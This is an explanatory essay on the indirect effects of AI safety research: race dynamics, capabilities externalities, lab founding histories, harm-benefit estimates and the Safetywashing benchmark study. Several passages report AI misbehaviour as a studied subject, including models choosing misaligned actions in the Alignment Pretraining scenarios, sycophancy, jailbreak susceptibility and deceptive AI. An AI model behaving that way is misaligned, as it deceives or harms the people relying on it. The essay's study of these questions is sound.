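# How people judge the indirect effects of research on AI risk and safety

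## How research can change AI risk indirectly

AI safety research aims to reduce the chance that artificial intelligence (AI) systems cause serious harm. Some of its effects are direct, as when a developer installs a new safeguard and the system misbehaves less often. Others are indirect, meaning they depend on how other people, organisations or AI systems respond to the work. A competitor may copy the technique, or a regulator may become less vigilant because the problem looks solved. People who do or fund safety research disagree about how large these indirect effects are and whether they do more harm than good overall. Their answers affect which projects they start and which results they publish.

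Suppose a safety team at an AI company publishes a training method that makes a language model more reliably do what its developer intends. The model now refuses more often when someone asks for help with a weapon. It also writes better summaries and makes fewer mistakes with instructions, so more customers pay for it. *Safeguarding the safeguards* (Guest, Aird and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2023) gives a real example, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model towards outputs that people rate highly. Developers have used RLHF both to improve summaries and to make models decline harmful requests. The paper defines alignment as the extent to which a system acts as its developer intended. A product that is aligned in this sense is usually more useful.

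Whether the team made the world safer by publishing depends partly on capabilities, which are what an AI system can do, safely or not. For Guest and colleagues, a system is more capable if it performs better at some set of tasks, or equally well on average over a wider set. The new revenue may pay for a more capable successor, which may arrive sooner than it otherwise would have. If it does, the team has shortened timelines, the estimates of when AI of a given power will arrive. This matters to safety partly because researchers use each generation of AI to study safety. According to *Against racing to AGI* (2025), if progress runs twice as fast, systems at any given level can serve safety research for only half as long before newer ones replace them.

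But the successor might have come just as soon without the team. The team's counterfactual effect is the difference between what happened and what would have happened without its work. *Considerations for trading off capabilities and safety impacts of AI research*, a forum post from the time of the language model GPT-2, contains the usual argument for not worrying, which is that someone else will probably produce the same advance, likely within six months. If that is right, the team is responsible only for the method being used six months earlier, not for everything the method ever does. This reduces the team's credit for the benefit too, since the extra refusals would also have come half a year later. The remaining total effect could be good or bad, and the details given so far don't settle which.

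### Six routes

Schmied (2026) wrote *A brief list of ways AI safety efforts could be net negative* because he knew of no good list that covered safety work broadly. It lists only harms, and covers regulation and activism as well as research. He puts the chance that safety work has been net positive so far at "maybe 60%", though he says he holds that figure very loosely. The harms that involve research, together with some from Guest and colleagues, mostly occur through six routes, which can also lead to benefits.

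The most obvious indirect effect comes from the reuse of techniques. Interpretability, the study of what happens inside a neural network, may help researchers catch a deceptive model, but it may also show engineers how to build a better one. Guest and colleagues cite Poli and colleagues (2023), who wrote that their work on letting models handle longer texts "would not have been possible" without inspiration from interpretability. Guest and colleagues doubt that such accidental advances add much overall, given how many people are trying to advance capabilities on purpose. Safeguards also spread through reuse. In *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022) point out that designers are more likely to include a safety feature once research has made it cheap. Their running example is anomaly detection, which flags unusual inputs or behaviour. Because people began working on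 it early, it could be simple and reliable enough for regulators to require when a crisis comes.

Research also shifts attention and money. After OpenAI released ChatGPT, Google's parent company Alphabet reportedly declared a "code red" and turned sharply towards AI products. Guest and colleagues take this as a sign that one company's useful system can prompt its rivals to invest. Warnings about AI can attract investment too, since an argument that AI could be very dangerous usually includes the claim that it could be very powerful. Research can also direct helpful attention to safety. Hendrycks and Mazeika note that a good safety benchmark (a standard test for comparing methods) makes a vague goal concrete and can draw a whole community to it. But attention to safety can do harm if it goes to the wrong work. In an October 2025 interview, reproduced in the compilation *Quotes*, Holden Karnofsky,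 who works on AI safety, imagined an alignment method that excites people, displaces an approach that would have worked, and then fails.

When research leads to recruitment or new organisations, the same company can both raise and lower AI risk. DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic were each founded, to varying degrees, because of concern about large-scale AI risk, and all three later advanced AI capabilities. Schmied calls this the most infamous item on his list. In *AMA*, a question-and-answer thread from spring 2021, Christiano said he had spent much of his time at OpenAI getting an alignment team started. He thought there was a reasonable chance that humanity would fail at alignment through poor execution under pressure, even if the problem was not especially hard, and that the best remedy was to have teams with practice on the most advanced models. Whether OpenAI's founding helped or hurt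 depends partly on what such teams achieve, and on who would have built the same models without OpenAI.

Research can affect the credibility of people who warn about AI and trust in the companies that build it. Schmied worries about "safety-washing", in which weak or misleading safety work improves a company's reputation without making its systems much safer. Research can also help real concerns get a hearing. *Considerations for trading off capabilities and safety impacts of AI research* includes the suggestion that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an early AI safety organisation with little standing among mainstream machine-learning researchers, should aim for a "hit publication", because those researchers' attitudes would matter when governments made policy. But the ideas most likely to produce a hit might also advance capabilities, so the work that gained MIRI credibility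 could increase risk in another way.

Safety research can also cause harm in a less obvious way, by making a system safe enough for its developer to release but not safe enough for society to benefit. Guest and colleagues call this the dangerous valley. It arises because a developer collects much of the value of a release but may bear only part of the harm from a disaster. Suppose a release is worth 10 to the developer and 20 to society as a whole (the developer included), while an accident would do 1,000 of harm to society, 100 of it to the developer. The developer will release once the chance of an accident falls below 10%, but society gains only if it is below 2%. Safety work that cuts the chance from 20% to 5% makes the system four times safer, but it also leads to a release that leaves society worse off on average. Further work that cuts the chance below 2% would make the release worthwhile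 for society.

A related worry is that solving the problems company leaders can see brings deployment forward and leaves less time for those they cannot, as Wei Dai (2025) argues in *Legible vs illegible AI safety problems*. Some researchers report this kind of risk about their own work. *Representation Engineering* (2023), a paper on making AI systems more transparent and controllable, states in its risk questionnaire that people may become less concerned about deceptive AI, and that developers or countries may then race harder. Research can also stop a release, for example when a test reveals a dangerous ability and the developer holds the model back.

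The remaining route is through the text used to train later AI systems. Developers train language models on huge amounts of internet text, including papers and fiction about AI that turns on its makers. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested whether this matters by training 6.9-billion-parameter models on text that differed only in its material about AI. They then gave each model scenarios in which it had to choose between an aligned and a misaligned action. The model trained on ordinary web text chose the misaligned action 45% of the time. Adding synthetic documents about misbehaving AI, at about 1% of the training text, raised that to 51%, while adding the same share about well-behaved AI lowered it to 9%.

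The harmful effect was weaker than the beneficial one. On questions for which the researchers had generated no matching documents, the model chose badly 40% of the time with or without the text about misbehaving AI, but only 6% of the time with the positive text. After the further training that turns a raw model into an assistant, and with a prompt asking for good conduct, the model trained on the positive documents chose badly 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the ordinary model. The model trained on extra misalignment documents also behaved better than the ordinary one, although Tice and colleagues found other ways of adding such documents that did cause lasting harm. Schmied had left this route off his main list, arguing that training data contains plenty of other material and that later training strongly discourages models from imitating doom stories. The experiment gives him some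 support on the harm, but it also suggests that writing about well-behaved AI has a sizeable benefit, at least in fairly small models answering multiple-choice questions.

### Why long routes are hard to judge

The work of the team with the obedient model could lead to harm through a chain of four links. Another company adopts the method, its product sells better as a result, it spends the extra revenue on a larger training run, and that run produces a dangerous system before adequate safeguards exist. Someone who gives each link a 50% chance, taking the earlier links as given, gets 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or about 6%, for the whole chain. Someone who gives each link 80% gets about 41%. Neither estimate is outlandish for a single link, and two people discussing just one link might feel that they roughly agree. But their estimates for the whole chain differ by a factor of about seven, and with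 six links the factor would be nearly seventeen.

It matters that each link is estimated taking the earlier links as given, because the same cause can make several links more likely. If AI products are booming, for example, the method is more likely to spread and the company is also more likely to reinvest what it earns. In such cases, a person who estimates each link in isolation and then multiplies will tend to get too low a number.

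The estimate also depends on the size of the effect, so a low probability does not by itself justify ignoring a route. A 6% chance of bringing dangerous AI eight weeks closer amounts to about half a week in expectation (the average over possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability). A 41% chance of bringing it one week closer amounts to slightly less.

Many small routes can also add up. If a piece of research has ten independent routes to some harm, each with a 6% chance, the chance that at least one leads to that harm is nearly 50%. Benefits add up in the same way, so a modest error in estimating either total can change whether the research seems to do more good than harm. Suppose someone estimates the harms at 40 on some scale and the benefits at 50. If they have underestimated the harms by a fifth, the harms are also 50 and the project has no net value.

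Hendrycks and Mazeika have a more basic objection to reasoning in chains. They write that specialists in the safety of complex systems have largely stopped tracing accidents back through a line of events to a single root cause, because this method leaves out feedback loops and background conditions. An organisation's safety culture, for example, can affect thousands of decisions without being the decisive factor in any of them. Requiring researchers to trace a direct path from their work to a particular disaster would exclude such influences. The multiplication above is sound for the one route it describes, but a small product is weak evidence that the research as a whole has little effect.

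### The order in which technologies arrive

The philosopher Nick Bostrom raised an early version of the question in *Existential Risks* (2002). He argued that nobody can reliably prevent the development of a feasible technology with large commercial potential, but that people can influence how fast technologies develop and perhaps in what order. He proposed differential technological development, which means slowing down dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that reduce the hazards of other technologies. In biology, that meant promoting vaccines, antiviral drugs and sensors while delaying biological weapons for as long as possible. He considered an advance that helped attack and defence equally to be neutral for security, unless a responsible country made it.

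On this view, one should ask whether the safety team's method speeds up safeguards more than it speeds up dangerous AI. Suppose dangerous AI would arrive in 120 months and the safeguard against it in 125, leaving five months of exposure. The team's method brings the AI forward by one month and the safeguard by eight. The safeguard now arrives two months before the AI, so the method helps even though it shortens timelines. If it instead brought the AI forward by eight months and the safeguard by one, the exposure would grow from five months to twelve. Guest and colleagues have this comparison in mind when they ask for a high ratio of progress on safeguards to progress on capabilities.

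Bostrom thought it desirable to get superintelligence early, because humanity would have to face its dangers at some point anyway and because superintelligence could help with other threats, such as destructive nanotechnology. On that view, a shorter timeline is partly a benefit, so two people who agree on every step by which a piece of research would speed up AI may still disagree about whether the result is good or bad.

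### Three positions

Christiano argues that the unintended harms of serious safety work are usually small compared with its intended benefits, because large changes to the world normally take deliberate effort. Hendrycks and Mazeika want safety researchers to show that their work improves safety relative to capabilities and, to be more cautious, to avoid advancing general capabilities at all. Others with the same concern would also consider withholding some findings. DiGiovanni (2026) argues in *Cluelessness* that we understand the total consequences of our actions too coarsely to justify preferring any action to another on those grounds, including publishing a safety method over withholding it, or the reverse.

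## The view that side effects of safety research are usually small

Someone in the 2021 question-and-answer thread asked Christiano to imagine that, 100 years on, his research had clearly been bad for the long-term future, and to explain how. Christiano gave five answers, roughly from most to least plausible. He might have crowded out people who would have done better work on alignment. He might have convinced others of something false, which he thought pretty likely in at least some important cases, since a person who is 80% sure and wins the argument still has a 20% chance of having misled everyone. He might have given irresponsible projects social cover, or made people worry less about alignment. His last answer was that his techniques might have brought dangerous AI much closer, either because developers needed them to build it or because they made it worth building.

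He also wrote that, for someone making a serious effort to do good, the possibility that the work doesn't matter is typically far more important than the possibility that it does harm, because changing the world a lot "usually just takes quite a bit of effort". A researcher can spend ten years trying to make AI safer and achieve very little, so it would be odd if she regularly made it much less safe without trying.

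This view is compatible with a lot of work turning out badly. Christiano guessed that about half of well-intentioned actions make the world worse in hindsight, because any action sets off accidents that nobody could have foreseen. If such accidents help as often as they harm, they cancel out on average and give no reason to drop a project. He thought the harms that people do foresee would rarely be large compared with the benefits, unless the project was predictably pointless to begin with. He expected the balance to be different for people who seek political power or set out to undermine someone else's plans.

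One participant replied that AI itself might be another exception. The field began with the well-meant aim of getting machines to do useful tasks, but the participant saw a serious chance of a very bad result and argued that people working in it should watch for harm. Christiano accepted that extreme caution can make sense in biosecurity, where he thinks it is easier to make things worse than better. He did not think the same of AI, because any safety researcher plays only a small part in advancing it.

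### A small share of capabilities and a large share of safety

Christiano wrote that he would be a small part of the effort to advance AI even if he worked on it full time, and that he isn't trying to advance it at all. He described himself as a much larger part of the work that people would regret not having finished if AI arrived too soon.

Suppose 50,000 people work on capabilities and 500 on safety, and everyone contributes equally within their own field. One safety researcher then accounts for 0.2% of safety progress. If she switched to capabilities, she would account for about 0.002% of progress there. If her safety research advances capabilities a tenth as much as switching would, it accounts for about 0.0002% of capabilities progress. In percentage terms, she speeds up safety a thousand times as much as capabilities. A given percentage speedup in capabilities may well do more harm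 than the same speedup in safety does good, but it would have to do more than a thousand times as much for her work to be harmful overall.

Christiano said the comparison fails if alignment work barely helps, but that he would then have a more important reason to stop, because he would be wasting his time.

The less likely a project is to help, the more its small harms should count. Suppose a project has a 10% chance of helping, while its side effects on capabilities occur either way. Its expected benefit is a tenth of the value of success, so a side effect that does harm equal to 5% of that value cancels half the expected benefit. A researcher could drop a project she knew would fail, but she usually doesn't know in advance.

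### An estimate with three factors

The most explicit version of the share argument is in a comment under *Don’t accelerate problems you’re trying to solve* (2023), a forum post arguing that people worried about AI catastrophe should demand overwhelming evidence before they advance capabilities in the name of safety. The commenter agrees that people should try to slow the development of unsafe AI and that, other things equal, researchers should choose topics that speed up capabilities as little as possible. But the commenter thinks the effect on capabilities should rarely decide which safety project someone picks, and asks anyone who disagrees to give numbers.

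The estimate uses three.

- A is the number of researchers working on existential safety (preventing human extinction or a similarly permanent catastrophe) divided by the number of all AI researchers. The commenter puts it at 1% or 10%, depending on how broadly one defines the work, and considers this very conservative.
- B is how much safety researchers speed up capabilities if they ignore side effects, compared with how much they would if they worked on capabilities directly. The commenter's guess is 10%.
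- C is how many times worse it is to speed up capabilities by a month than it is good to speed up safety research by a month. The commenter's guess is 10.

C is larger than 1 because safety research is only one of the things that prepare the world for powerful AI. If AI arrives a month earlier, lawmakers and everyone else who is preparing lose a month too. If ten kinds of preparation matter about equally, losing a month of all of them is ten times as bad as losing a month of safety research alone.

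If the safety researchers work for a month, they advance safety research by one month and capabilities by A × B months. Each month of capabilities progress is C times as bad as a month of safety research is good, so the harm is A × B × C times the benefit. With B at 0.1 and C at 10, the harm is 1% of the benefit if A is 1%, and 10% if A is 10%.

The result is very sensitive to B. With C kept at 10, the harm as a share of the benefit is:

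| B | A = 1% | A = 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1% | 10% |
| 100% | 10% | 100% |
| 1,000% | 100% | 1,000% |

If B is 100%, the harm cancels the benefit, and above that safety research does more harm than good. The commenter reports that other people in the safety community seem to put B closer to 100%, and often closer to 1,000% for "good alignment work", and regards this as the most interesting disagreement. Absurd as it sounds, a value above 100% would mean that safety researchers advance capabilities more by accident than they would on purpose. This could happen if thinking about safety leads people to better ideas than thinking about performance does. RLHF is the best-known candidate for a safety technique with an unusually large effect on capabilities. Both the commenter's 10% and the higher figures are guesses with no measurements behind them.

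A high C can also reverse the result. Someone who thinks there are 100 equally important kinds of preparation would set C at 100, and with A and B both at 10%, the harm would then equal the benefit. Nate Soares of MIRI argues that alignment progress is serial, meaning each step has to wait for the one before, while many people can advance capabilities in parallel. If so, hiring more safety researchers later cannot make up for a lost month, which is another reason to set C higher. The commenter disagrees and says Soares offers little support for the claim.

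Correcting the first version of the estimate makes it more favourable to safety research. That version counts safety research as a tenth of everything that makes the world safer, but counts capabilities research as the only thing that shortens timelines. More computing power, experience with products and a growing skilled workforce also shorten them. The commenter puts capabilities research at under 30% of the total, which would lower the range to between 0.3% and 3%, and settles on about 1%.

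The other correction is that researchers who avoid 30% of safety topics lose even the easiest and most valuable work in those topics. The commenter guesses that this is at least two to four times as bad as doing 30% less of everything. If side effects cancel only 1% or even 10% of the benefit of the research, even a 30% loss would be far more than researchers could gain by removing every side effect. I think this is the most useful part of the calculation because it accounts for the work lost through avoidance.

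The view that side effects are usually small is a weaker argument against avoiding a few selected topics, because the side effects may be concentrated there. If one topic accounted for 1% of the benefit of safety research and half of the side effects, researchers could drop it and lose little of the benefit.

According to another comment in a related discussion, if 10% of all AI researchers worked on safety without worrying about side effects, they would speed up overall progress by less than 1%. The reasoning is that even 10% more people working directly on capabilities would add only about 3%, since researchers get in each other's way and progress depends heavily on computing power. Safety researchers would add less because they aren't trying to advance capabilities. Over ten years, a 1% speedup would bring AI forward by about five weeks.

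This figure covers only the acceleration, so the right comparison is with A × B, without C. With A and B both at 10%, A × B is 1%, or 0.3% after the correction for other causes of progress. The two estimates agree, as expected, because both start from headcount and assume that safety researchers contribute much less to capabilities than people who work on them directly.

### Whether small effects grow

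An argument in *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve* would undermine both estimates: AI progress looks exponential, so a small improvement today could lead to a large one later. A graph in the post shows that shifting an exponential curve slightly upward makes lethal AI arrive much sooner.

A commenter objected that the "slight" shift in the graph equals a third to a half of all the time remaining. In an exponential model, a discovery that would have taken the rest of the field a month brings every later milestone forward by a month. Suppose capabilities double every year and a discovery raises them by 1% overnight. Any later threshold then arrives about five days sooner, whether the discovery comes this year or in five years, even though the gap in capabilities between the two curves keeps widening. The time saved is also constant in any other model where the speed of progress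 depends only on the level AI has already reached.

It stops being true if the discovery changes something else, such as how much investors spend. The post's defenders gave the example of a discovery that attracts an extra $2 billion in investment, which grows by 20% a year to more than $12 billion after ten years. This is a better argument than the graph, though the extra money becomes a larger share of total investment only if it grows faster than the rest. It also means the worry is more about attention and money than techniques, so a product launch or a striking chart could matter more than a method that makes models slightly better.

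### Being right before everyone else

Headcount is a poor guide to influence if some researchers understand AI much better than others. A participant in Christiano's thread argued that if safety researchers are broadly correct about AI, they are probably right about some important things that the rest of the field has got wrong, and so might contribute as much to capabilities as a much larger group. The participant still agreed with Christiano's overall point, but thought he sometimes overestimated how obvious things were to other machine-learning researchers.

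The founding of DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic is the best test of the view that safety research usually has small side effects. In *What just happened?* (2026), Richard Ngo, who joined DeepMind in 2018 and OpenAI in 2021, argues that alignment researchers played a major part in advancing AI at all three companies.

Some safety researchers saw early that fairly ordinary neural networks would keep improving if developers made them larger and trained them with more computing power. Around 2018 Dario Amodei, then at OpenAI and already the lead author of the safety paper *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, wrote an unpublished document arguing for this. Ngo remembers Jan Leike telling DeepMind's safety team in 2019 that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most intellectual work people can, might be about six years away. Ngo thinks almost nobody else at DeepMind was sympathetic,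 apart from its co-founder Shane Legg. Amodei and Leike wrongly expected AGI to have arrived by now, but Ngo credits them with foreseeing much faster progress than nearly everyone else did.

Legg gave talks about the dangers of AGI before he helped found DeepMind. He later started both its technical safety team and a secretive team that tried to build AGI. The company's senior scientists preferred to train agents in virtual worlds and paid little attention to OpenAI's first language models. According to Ngo, that changed when Geoffrey Irving, a safety researcher, arrived from OpenAI. In 2020 Irving and Jack Rae began work on Gopher, DeepMind's first large language model. If Ngo is right, one safety researcher changed the direction of a large company, an effect that a calculation based on headcount would miss. It is less clear how much time this saved, because OpenAI published GPT-3 the same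 year and DeepMind would presumably have noticed.

At OpenAI, Amodei pushed to scale up language models from GPT-1 to GPT-2 and then GPT-3, arguing that stronger models would help alignment research. Ngo understands that Irving supported this strategy and that Christiano opposed it internally. Ngo wasn't at OpenAI yet, so for these years he relies on what colleagues told him and on books by the journalists Karen Hao and Sebastian Mallaby. Amodei later left with several colleagues to found Anthropic. By one account, most of a $580 million funding round for Anthropic came from rationalists and effective altruists, overlapping communities long concerned about AI risk, who found the company's commitment to safety convincing.

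Founding a company did not guarantee that safety concerns would prevail inside it. A former member of DeepMind's communications and policy staff, replying to Ngo, recalls that the company guided researchers to dismiss questions about existential risk as science-fiction alarmism, and that changing this took months of internal advocacy. People worried about AI risk could apparently have a large effect on how soon the technology arrived but a much smaller effect on how carefully a company talked about it.

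### Deliberate acceleration and side effects

Those who think side effects are small can reasonably answer that hardly any of this history was a side effect. In the discussion that contains the 1% estimate, the same commenter grants that safety-minded people may have sped up AI by getting the field to spend money on scale sooner, especially through GPT-3. But they did so deliberately, believing it would be a big advance in capabilities. This fits Christiano's claim that large changes usually take effort. A commenter on *Don’t accelerate problems you’re trying to solve* likewise considers deliberate acceleration a much bigger issue than the side effects of safety research. This commenter thinks OpenAI has probably been bad for existential safety and that Anthropic's expected impact seems good, but feels "significant unease" about the plan.

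However, safety research supplied part of the reason for building the larger models. Hao reports Amodei saying in 2019 that OpenAI wanted a language model strong enough for a meaningful conversation about human values. Irving told Mallaby that his team had struggled to get models to follow instructions, and so decided to make the models stronger. These researchers treated more capable models as tools for safety research. A reader can keep B at 10% only by counting GPT-3 as capabilities work rather than as a side effect of safety research.

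A few such cases could account for most of the total side effects. Suppose 95% of safety researchers have a B of 10%, and the other 5% each advance capabilities 20 times as much as an ordinary capabilities researcher. The average B is then about 110%. With A at 10% and C at 10, the field does slightly more harm than good, even though 19 out of 20 researchers have small side effects. So Christiano could be right that side effects are *usually* small, even if the total is not.

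How much the founders changed also depends on who would have taken their place. Hao argues that AI development on this scale could only have come from OpenAI. Ngo disagrees, because computing was getting cheaper and others would eventually have built large language models. But he points out that the most likely replacements also had alignment-motivated researchers, who justified their work by saying that someone else would do it. If three companies would each release a convincing chatbot within six months of one another, and the next developer would need another three years, then each company brings the technology forward by at most six months, but together they bring it forward by about three years. A founder who thinks only about her own company misses this combined effect. The A × B × C estimate includes it because it counts all safety researchers at once.

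Ngo does not claim to know that the acceleration was bad for the world, because that would require a kind of large-scale reasoning about consequences that he doesn't trust himself to do. He complains that people who said they were advancing alignment over capabilities ended up doing something else. Sam Marks, who leads Anthropic's scalable oversight team (which studies how people can supervise AI on tasks they find hard to check), agrees that alignment work has often made AI more commercially valuable, but objects that Ngo seems to treat its benefits as close to zero. Marks writes that current systems could cause a lot of havoc and mostly don't because they refrain from it. If safety research deserves some credit for that, then a list of the ways it sped up AI leaves out an important benefit.

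### After the field caught up

People who were right early lose their advantage once others come to agree with them. *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve* acknowledges that before ChatGPT, few researchers worked at the cutting edge and they faced little market pressure. Investors now have little need for safety researchers to tell them that scale works. Ngo cites a report that five technology companies spend more on capital investment than the world invests in oil and gas production. In a field of that size, B may have fallen back towards 10%. Marks, who works at Anthropic, provides some support for this. He thinks AI developers compete far more on intelligence than on anything else, with alignment more secondary.

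But the change that lowers B also raises C. The commenter who proposed the three factors thought C had been much less than 10 in the past, because an early arrival would have interrupted little useful preparation, and expected it to rise as the wider world responded to AI. If safety researchers now have half as much influence on capabilities (B) and each lost month does twice as much harm (C), the ratio of harm to benefit stays the same.

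The early influence also produced institutions that still exist. *Mikhail Samin's Shortform* claims that dozens of people work on capabilities at Anthropic because they think it is good for the world to have that company at the frontier, and that they wouldn't do the same work at OpenAI or Google DeepMind. Samin thinks they are mistaken. If he is right about their motives, concern about safety still brings skilled people into capabilities research. However, dozens is a small number compared with the whole industry, and he doesn't say how he arrived at it.

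Individual safety researchers can also hold unusual power. In September 2026 Christiano joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the charity that controls OpenAI. One critic, commenting on his *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI nonprofit board*, wrote that ties to the company had led safety researchers, including Christiano and the critic, to act with too little integrity. The appointment makes Christiano's share of the headcount a poor measure of the size of his influence. It is little evidence of the direction of that influence, because a board member could slow the company down as well as speed it up.

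Safety researchers may also be early again. Ngo expects methods for judging work with no easily checked answer to be the next big bottleneck in capabilities, and scalable oversight researchers are trying to develop these methods. He is more worried about attempts to automate alignment research, since a model that is better at it will probably be better at capabilities research too. For that kind of project, B might be close to 100%, and with A at 10% and C at 10, the harm would be about as large as the benefit. Marks thinks the plan of using each generation of AI to help make the next one safe has some chance of working. If it does, even modest improvements in how far people can trust today's models would be worth a lot.

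## The view that safety researchers should avoid or withhold work that advances capabilities

If a few kinds of safety research cause most of the harm, researchers could try to recognise them in advance and avoid them, which is roughly what Hendrycks and Mazeika propose. Others with the same worry think the research is worth doing but that its results should stay within a small group. Both proposals require researchers to predict how strangers will use an idea, and both give up some useful safety work to slow the advance of capabilities.

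### Capabilities externalities

Hendrycks and Mazeika use "general capabilities" to mean things like accuracy on typical tasks and reasoning on typical problems. Suppose a researcher wants a model to get better at noticing unusual inputs. She could improve only that skill, or she could train a model that is better at nearly everything, including that skill. Her safety score rises either way, but in the second case the rise in general ability is a capabilities externality. A smarter model makes fewer blunders, but it can also do more damage if someone misuses it, so she can't tell from the safety score alone whether the total risk has fallen.

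Hendrycks and Mazeika ask researchers to report how much a method improves the safety score and how much it improves a standard measure of general ability. For image classifiers, the general measure could be accuracy on ImageNet, a large set of labelled photographs. More accurate classifiers tend to be better at detecting anomalies, but Hendrycks and Mazeika show that some methods improve detection without much change in accuracy.

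Researchers can sometimes avoid advancing capabilities by narrowing their goal. Making a model more truthful can mean making it more accurate, better calibrated (so that its confidence matches how often it is right) or more honest about what it believes. Because accuracy is a capability, some safety researchers recommend working on calibration and honesty instead. They also warn against training models on people's preferences about tasks such as summarising and coding, because users prefer smarter models. Researchers could instead model longer-lasting human values, such as friendship and knowledge.

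To get researchers to think about this, they wrote the X-risk sheet, a questionnaire of 15 questions that authors can fill in for their own papers. ("X-risk" is short for existential risk.) Eight questions are about how the work could make advanced AI safer, and six are about the balance between safety and capabilities. For two of those six, authors write a short answer, first explaining how the work improves safety more than capabilities, and then arguing against themselves by describing a way it could speed up capabilities or bring catastrophe closer. The other four are boxes to tick:

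- The work makes progress on tasks that usually belong to capabilities research.
- It helps with general goals such as reasoning, planning, efficiency or following clear instructions.
- The skill it studies goes along with general cognitive ability or education in people.
- It improves safety along with other capabilities, or as a result of improving them.

A ticked box is some evidence of an externality, but it doesn't settle whether the work is harmful overall.

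Hendrycks and Mazeika include a completed sheet for Jiminy Cricket, a project they both worked on that uses 25 text adventure games to test whether AI agents behave morally. To run their experiments in a reasonable time, the team changed a popular software library so that it generated text from GPT-2 more efficiently. Hendrycks and Mazeika admit on the sheet that this contributes to capabilities research. But they leave the box for general goals empty, even though efficiency is one of those goals, because other tools already offered similar speedups. People use the same counterfactual argument to defend much riskier work. It is probably right in this case, but Hendrycks and Mazeika were assessing their own project and didn't have to convince anyone else.

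### A rule instead of a ratio

In an online discussion, Hendrycks agreed that what ultimately matters is whether research improves safety relative to capabilities. But he still thinks researchers should aim to advance capabilities as little as possible instead of estimating how the two compare for each project. He relies on a distinction in moral philosophy between what makes an action right and how people should choose actions. For example, a driver who only cares about avoiding accidents may do better by always stopping at red lights than by judging each junction separately.

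His reason is that AI researchers are under pressure to judge badly. They can gain a lot by making models smarter, their competitors are doing it too, and the effects are uncertain enough that they can usually justify it. He also expects the rule to work better as the field grows. If a safety researcher may advance any capability that she expects to reduce risk later, her work becomes hard to distinguish from ordinary AI research.

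Whether he is right depends on how biased researchers are. Suppose a researcher can always do a safe project, which does 2 units of good and has no effect on capabilities. Sometimes she can instead do a riskier project, which does 10 units of good but also does harm: 5 units in half of cases and 15 in the other half. If she estimates the harm accurately, she accepts only the riskier projects that do 5 units of harm, and she gains 3.5 units on average each time she has the choice. If wishful thinking leads her to underestimate every harm by half, she accepts all the riskier projects and gains nothing on average. Under Hendrycks's rule she always does the safe project and gains 2 units. The rule therefore improves a biased researcher's results, but it reduces an accurate researcher's gains by more than two-fifths.

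The commenter who put the total speedup from safety research below 1% took the other side in this discussion. For the same amount of labour, the commenter would rather have ten units of safety progress and one of capabilities than one unit of safety progress and none of capabilities. Ranking the options by the ratio of safety to capabilities progress would favour the second, because dividing by zero makes its ratio infinite. The commenter suggested instead taking the safety progress and subtracting X times the acceleration in timelines, where X represents how bad acceleration is. The first option is then worth 10 − X and the second is worth 1, so the first is better as long as X is below 9. The commenter had not seen any reasonable estimate from opponents that would justify so much emphasis on externalities.

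They also disagree about what counts as a capability. The commenter points out that companies can't use AI for many purposes because it is unreliable or confidently says false things. Research that fixes either problem makes AI more valuable, so avoiding every such effect would mean giving up on realistic approaches to safety. Hendrycks replies that being valuable is different from being generally capable. He accepts that companies are more likely to deploy systems that seem safe, but considers this effect very small compared with that of working on capabilities directly. Someone who worried about every such effect, he argues, would also have to stop discussing AI risk, because the discussion attracts investment.

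This makes his rule less strict than it sounds. It allows most research on adversarial robustness, which helps models resist inputs designed to fool them, because such research tends to lower ordinary accuracy. But the rule doesn't address several of the routes to harm described earlier. For example, it would allow a safeguard that doesn't make a model smarter but makes it just safe enough for a company to release too early.

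The two sides are closer on whether safety researchers should build more powerful models to study them. Hendrycks and Mazeika say that safety researchers can leave this to the rest of the field and study the models when they arrive. The commenter tentatively agrees, reasoning that most of the easy discoveries about a new model can still be made a little later.

### Testing safety benchmarks

Researchers can follow the rule only if they can tell safety and capabilities apart. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) tried to distinguish the two by measurement in *Safetywashing*, a paper for which Hendrycks contributed the idea.

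They collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 tests of general ability, such as mathematics and medical questions. They used principal component analysis to find the weighted combination of scores on which the models differed most, and used it as each model's capabilities score. This single score accounted for about 71% of the variation across the tests. They set up every safety benchmark so that a higher score meant a safer model. They then ranked the models by capabilities and by their results on each safety benchmark, and calculated how well the two rankings matched. A correlation of 100% means that the rankings are identical, 0% that they are unrelated, and −100% that one is the reverse of the other.

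For comparison, the capabilities tests had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another. Ren and colleagues call anything below 40% low. Around half of the safety benchmarks turned out to be closely tied to capabilities, and the results covered almost the whole range:

| Benchmark | What a high score means | Correlation with capabilities |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | The model understands long passages | 88.8% |
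| ETHICS | It recognises everyday moral considerations | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | It avoids common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | It gives answers that people tend to prefer | 78.7% |
| Human jailbreaks | It resists tricks meant to get harmful answers | −31.4% |
| Sycophancy | It doesn't just repeat the user's preferred answer | −66.8% |
| WMDP biosecurity | It lacks knowledge that could help with biological weapons | −87.5% |

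A company could raise its scores on the first four benchmarks just by training a larger model, and then present the result as progress on safety, a practice known as safetywashing. QuALITY is on the list because researchers have used it in experiments on scalable oversight.

Even the choice of formula can affect how closely a measure of calibration tracks accuracy. Suppose one model is right 95% of the time and always reports 95% confidence, while another is right 60% of the time and always reports 60%. Both are perfectly calibrated. But the Brier score, a common measure of calibration, includes a term equal to the chance of being right times the chance of being wrong. That term is about 0.05 for the first model and 0.24 for the second, so the second looks about five times worse just because it is less accurate. In language models, Ren and colleagues found a 95.5% correlation between the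 Brier score and accuracy, but only 20.1% with a formula that leaves out the extra term.

These correlations are more informative about benchmarks than about the side effects of research. A high correlation means that smarter models score better, but a method can raise the score without making models smarter. For example, a researcher could train a model out of common misconceptions without improving anything else. Ren and colleagues know this, but they argue that once a benchmark is popular, people stop holding the model fixed and raise their scores more easily by using a more capable model.

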